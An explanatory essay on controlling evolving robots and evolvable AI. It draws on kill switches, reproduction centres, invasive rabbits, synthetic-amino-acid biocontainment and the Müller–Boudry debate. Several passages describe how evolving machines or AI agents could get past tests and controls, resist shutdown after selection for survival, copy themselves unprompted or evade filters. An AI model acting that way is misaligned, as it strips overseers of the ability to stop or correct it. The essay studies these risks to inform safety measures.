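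The Moon project needs exponential growth but not mutation, so it can give up evolution. Robot breeding does need mutation, but it can give up reproduction in the wild because it can manage without exponential growth. Both schemes avoid machines that multiply freely and also change. This difference in purpose explains most of the apparent change of mind. However, Ellery and Eiben admit that error correction may only slow evolution down, in which case a large enough lunar population would eventually evolve as it multiplied.

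They are also sceptical that people could let machines learn and evolve but steer the process, for example with a more prescriptive fitness function. They write that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion. This verdict is harder to reconcile with the 2021 proposal, but it concerns steering evolution more than limiting births, so it applies more to value loading and robot breeding than to the reproduction centre itself.

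Taken literally, the warning is too strong. In the illustration above, an imperfect test reduces the number of dangerous robots from about 36 a year to one every three years. The test would do more harm than good only if it led people to take much bigger risks, for instance by building a hundred times as many robots. This could happen if nobody would release evolving robots without a test, because a test that works 99% of the time would then lead to an accident every three years where there would have been none. Whether partial control is worse than none depends on what people would do without it, and Ellery and Eiben don't discuss this.

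### Evolution without human oversight

The 2021 paper ends by recommending evolving robots for seafloors, rainforests, very deep mines and other planets, where they could develop "without the need for direct human oversight". A reproduction centre would be least convenient in these same places. A robot in a mine could send its genotype to the surface, but its child would have to travel back down, and staff could test the child only in an imitation of the mine. Breeders can accept these drawbacks because they plan to stop evolution before sending the robots out.

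If every new robot in a space colony came from Earth, there would be little point in robots that reproduce, so the colony would need its own production centre. Eiben's insistence on central production presumably extends to space colonies. But a central unit is a safety measure only if somebody can switch it off. On another planet, people would have to do this by radio, through equipment that the robots might be maintaining. Controlling an ingredient may not help either. Ellery and Eiben point out that the salt embargo would not work on Mars.

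Eiben told Rijcken that the colony's robots would first have to evolve until they could survive for a long time, and only then take on work for people, such as building houses. After generations of selection for survival, the robots might be very good at staying in operation, which would be a problem if people needed to stop them.

Eiben says that people must first address the problems of safety and runaway evolution that such colonies raise, and his wording, "direct" oversight, leaves room for indirect oversight. Distance would also protect people on Earth, but not the people who eventually moved into the houses. Eiben's case for central control is a reason not to launch a colony until somebody shows how to stop one from far away.

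### Would it be wrong to use the kill switch?

Eiben and his co-authors also raise a moral objection to their own proposal. Evolving robots would reproduce, move and consume energy, as living things do, and would be products of evolution as well as human design. If people came to see the robots as a form of life, they might feel obligations towards them, as many do towards whales and dogs. They might want to protect the population as a species, and ask whether the kill switch turns off a machine or kills a living being. These concerns could limit how far people were willing to control the robots.

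The switch only prevents births and doesn't kill any robots, so the objection is weaker than the switch's name suggests. If staff keep a log of every genotype, they could also restart the population later. An off switch that shuts down individual robots raises the question of killing more directly, though people might be able to turn those robots back on.

It is also unclear whether being alive is enough for moral standing. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, and few people think that taking antibiotics needs a moral justification. Some philosophers do think that being alive is enough. *Consider the Xenobot*, a paper on the moral standing of intelligent machines, lists criteria that environmental ethicists have proposed, including "being alive" and being genuinely goal-directed. Many of these proposals explicitly exclude technology, but that would be harder to justify for technology that had evolved.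 Other people think that only beings with feelings matter morally. On that view, the robots' moral standing depends on whether they can suffer, and we can't tell that from the fact that they reproduce and evolve.

People's sympathy for a robot also wouldn't settle whether it deserves protection. Elsewhere in the same paper, Eiben and his co-authors treat affection for robots as a weakness that robots could evolve to exploit. If they are right, people may feel strongly that a robot deserves protection only because of features such as big eyes.

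Bryson thinks people should avoid the problem by not building machines that are moral patients, meaning beings to whom others owe duties. She says people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She argues that whether a machine becomes a moral patient is partly up to us, because people design both the machine and the ethical system it has to fit into. Building one could divert resources from other people and let manufacturers blame the machine for their own decisions. Not building it harms no one, unless machines that nobody has built have rights. Eiben and his co-authors cite a later version of this argument.

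Bryson's argument depends on designers being able to leave suffering out. She is confident they can do this in machines they design, but says that in evolved intelligence the distress of being subordinate may be an unavoidable result of selection. Evolving robots fall in between, because people design the evolutionary process and selection shapes the robots. Even if a designer left out anything resembling fear, it might still evolve if frightened robots lasted longer. Following Bryson's advice in robot evolution is therefore more demanding than it first appears, because it would mean either checking every generation for signs of suffering, which nobody knows how to do reliably, or not letting robots evolve very far.

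*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) also recommends against designing AI systems whose moral standing is unclear, partly because they could mislead their users. But it adds that people who do create conscious agents may owe them something like what parents owe their children. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* similarly argues that sufficiently sophisticated artificial life could have rights, and that its creators may have special obligations to it. On this view, people would have a greater duty to justify using the kill switch because they had made the robots. Bryson's advice can only be followed before the robots exist, so it doesn't cover what the staff of a reproduction centre would owe to a population that had already evolved the capacity to suffer. Preventing more births would still be easier to defend than switching off the robots already there.

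## What do invasive species, contained microbes and domestic animals suggest?

Nobody has yet had to control a population of evolving robots, but people have tried for centuries to control living things that reproduce. Eiben and his co-authors mention that experience only briefly. In 2021 Eiben, Ellers and colleagues compared robots to locusts, ants and wasps, and named their escape scenario after *Jurassic Park*. Ten years earlier, Eiben and colleagues had compared robot evolution to research on germs and viruses.

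Neither Eiben nor Ellers appears to have compared evolving robots to invasive species, although Ellers has studied such species. Her VU Amsterdam page lists a 2020 paper on how invasions and urban development affect communities of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A TechRadar headline, *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, makes the comparison for AI in general. The comparison is still a good test of the 2021 proposal, because an invasive species is a population that people released and then could not take back.

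### Releases that people could not undo

A 2023 global assessment of invasive species by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews the evidence on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 species that people have introduced outside their natural range. It found evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them, so about nine in ten have caused no known harm. The harmful species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions, usually together with other causes.

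Rabbits in Australia show that a small introduction can start an invasion. People brought rabbits there many times from 1788 onwards, but for about seventy years none spread far. In 1859 a settler, Thomas Austin, imported 24 from England. Alves and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, used genetic evidence to trace the invasion to Austin's rabbits. The earlier arrivals were mostly domestic, but Austin's had wild ancestry, which the researchers argue made them better suited to the Australian environment.

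A record of harmless robots is weak evidence that a new design is safe. Releasing rabbits would have looked safe to anyone watching for the first seventy years, and it would be easy to make the same mistake with evolving robots. If each new design had a 1% chance of causing serious trouble, seventy designs in a row would still turn out harmless about half the time.

Early action matters because eradication works best while a population is small and isolated. IPBES reports that 88% of eradication attempts on islands have succeeded. But rabbits still live on mainland Australia, where the government released the myxoma virus in 1950. At first the virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years milder strains had spread and the rabbits had begun to evolve resistance.

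Escaped robots would be much easier to stop than rabbits, at least for now, because rabbits need little more than grass to multiply. Twenty-four escaped robots could not increase their number without a factory. The risk of robots multiplying stays small until they can make their own motors and processors or get somebody to supply them.

Robots are also easier to trace than invasive animals. A ranger may learn of an invasion only when someone happens to see one of the animals, but staff who keep a log of robot births could use it to find a misbehaving robot's relatives and try to recall them all.

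### Microbes that depend on people

In *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk noted that synthetic biologists, who engineer living cells, were already working on kill switches such as suicide genes, which make a cell kill itself under chosen conditions. They warned that evolution might bypass any such switch, and that "bio-hazard can turn into robo-hazard".

A suicide gene fails if a mutation breaks it in one cell, because that cell survives when the others die and its descendants take over. A mutation is less likely to free a cell from dependence on a nutrient, because the cell has to gain an ability rather than lose one. But a microbe that needs a natural nutrient may find it in the soil or get it from other microbes. In 2015 two teams addressed this problem by making bacteria depend on an amino acid, a building block of proteins, that does not occur in nature.

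Cells read their genes in three-letter words called codons. Both teams used a strain of *E. coli* in which geneticists had already replaced every instance of the codon TAG, so that it was free to take on a new meaning. The containment works like this:

1. Engineers add machinery that makes the cell read TAG as "insert the synthetic amino acid here".
2. They write TAG into genes that the cell can't live without.
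3. If people supply the amino acid, the cell makes working proteins and grows. If they stop, it can't make those proteins properly and its growth fails.

In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, Rovner and colleagues (2015) put TAG into 22 essential genes in various combinations. Their best strain had TAG in three of them. They cultured about 100 billion cells, for 7 days on solid medium or 20 days in liquid, and detected none that had escaped.

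Mandell and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, also redesigned essential proteins to need the synthetic amino acid to work properly, so a mutation that swaps in a natural amino acid is unlikely to save the cell. They found no escapes among about a trillion cells, while US National Institutes of Health guidelines allow one survivor in 100 million.

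Using three genes helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A single mutation in the cell's reading machinery could make it insert a natural amino acid at every TAG, which would defeat all three safeguards. Rovner and colleagues therefore also deleted some of the genes that could mutate in this way. Similarly, if a robot population's birth log, safety tests and flight recorders all ran on one computer network, a single fault could disable them all.

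Finding no escapes does not mean that the escape rate is zero. If none of *n* cells escapes, the highest rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

If none of a trillion cells escaped in a test, the true escape rate could still be as high as three in a trillion. A 1,000-litre tank with a billion cells per millilitre holds a thousand trillion cells, so up to about 3,000 could escape. There would be far fewer robots, so a much higher escape rate might be tolerable, but nobody can test a safeguard on a trillion robots. If none of 20 robots got past it, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

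In *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution and in coculture with mammalian cells*, Kunjapur and colleagues (2021) grew three populations of bacteria that depended on a synthetic amino acid for 100 days, gradually reducing the supply. None evolved to live without it, but they did evolve to grow normally on a tenth of the concentration their ancestors had needed. Rationing an ingredient may likewise lead robots to evolve to need less of it, and an embargo would then take longer to work.

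Ellery and Eiben's proposal to deny salt and metals to machines on the Moon relies on the same idea of dependence, but it is weaker in two respects. First, salt and tungsten exist in nature, and on Earth robots might salvage motors from scrap. Second, a microbe without its amino acid stops growing and may die, whereas a robot that can't get tungsten only loses the ability to reproduce. A closer equivalent would be something that robots use up, such as battery charge that only an authorised charger can supply.

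Ellery and Eiben mention another option, similar to biological containment, in which engineers design self-replicating machines so brittle that any mutation leaves them unable to reproduce. They compare these machines to the mule, which is normally sterile. This design might suit the Moon, but not a robot breeding farm, which needs useful mutations.

### Can people breed AI as safely as cattle?

Farmers have controlled the reproduction of domestic animals far more successfully than anyone has controlled invasive rabbits. In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels asked how far this kind of control could extend to "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They contrast breeding with "ecosystem" evolution, in which nobody sets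 the criteria for selection and whatever copies itself best spreads. In computer experiments with ecosystem evolution, even very simple programs have evolved to cheat and to live off one another.

Like Eiben, they want reproduction to remain under central human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that this control must be "absolute and complete". This is because they expect imperfect control of AI to favour whatever can get around it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply.

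This demand is easier to justify for software than for robots. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic can multiply by themselves, but a robot that gets past an inspector still needs the reproduction centre to build its offspring. People therefore get another chance to stop the design in every generation, if they find out what is wrong with it.

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry argued in 2025 that today's AI is closer to a domestic animal than to a wild one. In their abstract, which Boudry reproduces in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they accept that AI may meet the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents, and that breeders can select for docility. They agree that AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

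Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders have selected for traits such as the taste of milk or the colour of fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. He points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control.

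Chess is a poor example because a chess program can only choose moves, which gives it no way to get around its owner however well it plays. An AI agent that writes code and uses other computers has many ways. Neither AI nor evolving robots would need a desire to escape in order to do so. Whether more capable robots are harder to control depends on what breeders select. A gripper that turns objects faster is no harder to control, but a robot that is better at working out what people want might also be better at getting past them.

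They also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are public. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users may select for virality or evading filters even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, with no central programme. He says AI bred by criminals would still be domesticated, and he thinks breeders' varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one dangerous direction.

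He is right that this isn't blind selection, but that doesn't help much with control, because people can breed domestic animals to be dangerous, as they have with fighting dogs. If there is only one breeder, people know whom to ask to stop, but if there are thousands, stopping most of them leaves the others breeding, and those may be the ones with the worst intentions. This is a reason to limit the number of robot reproduction centres even if every robot they produce is obedient.

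The history of invasions has evidence for both sides. Australia's domestic rabbits failed to spread where wild ones succeeded, which suggests that breeding can leave animals poorly equipped for life without people. But domestic cats, pigs and goats have all gone feral and done great damage. Boudry expects any feral AI to end up in a long arms race with its pursuers, as computer viruses have, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. But those hosts and parasites, and predators and prey, mostly evolved together. Invasive species often meet prey with no defences, which is partly why they have contributed to so many extinctions.

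### How close is the danger?

Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he condensed his essay into a commentary for *PNAS*. His main complaint is that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is to evolving without human control. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry points out that people still choose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring.

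In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Breeders of complex AI have to judge a system by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. The nursery exam for robots has the same weakness.

They also say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could lead to ecosystem evolution. They acknowledge that self-copying is not yet evolution. The copies would also have to vary in heritable ways that affect how many further copies they make.

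They argue that the stakes are high enough for governments to act before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry largely agrees about what to do: he supports their safety measures and thinks governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild. The disagreement about timing matters more for burdensome restrictions, such as limits on publishing model weights, than for a ban that both sides accept.

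Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system. These properties also apply to evolving robots, with differences that show how much a reproduction centre would control.

| Property | AI agents | Robots from a reproduction centre |
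|---|---|---|
| Copying | A system starts new instances of itself | Machines at the centre build each robot |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code | Genotype |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging models | Mutation and recombination |
| Selection | Benchmarks, engagement, sales, evasion | Task scores, mate choice or a breeder |
| Access to the world | Browsers, cloud computing, robots | The robot's own body |

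Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, similar to the family tree in Eiben's proposal. They also want fixed conditions for release: agents must be unable to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers must be able to revoke each variant and show that it passes a shutdown test. The 2021 robot proposal includes the records and a kill switch but doesn't specify what result would make staff use the switch.

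*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracking how risk changes from one version to the next and through inheritance, and separating the rate of failure from the number of opportunities to fail. If a centre's harmful incidents doubled along with its output, the robots would be no more dangerous than before. But if its output had stayed the same, something in the population would have changed.

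### Why software is harder to contain

A robot needs a factory, so closing the only reproduction centre stops all new robots. Software can be copied wherever there is suitable computing, so copies can keep running elsewhere after one data centre closes. Large AI models need powerful hardware, but many organisations own such hardware and use it for ordinary work. Rules such as those of Rana and Singh are meant to create a bottleneck for AI like the one robots already have because their bodies are difficult to make.

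Improvements can also spread faster in software. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria that acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. An AI system might similarly find useful code and add it to its own. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical comparison of kinds of evolution, concludes that adaptation speeds up when offspring inherit what their parents learned, and speeds up further when the system itself helps generate and select the variants, provided it learns well enough.

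Robots could benefit from this too. In 2012 Eiben and colleagues suggested that designers might let robots pass on learned skills, which biological evolution does not normally allow. Each body would still take hours to build, but its controller could start with everything its parents had learned.

A robot's genotype is also software. If someone copied it from the centre's files, closing the centre would not delete the copy, and anyone with the copy and suitable equipment could build the robot. As such equipment improves, containment through a reproduction centre will depend more on keeping its files secure and stopping other people from opening their own centres.
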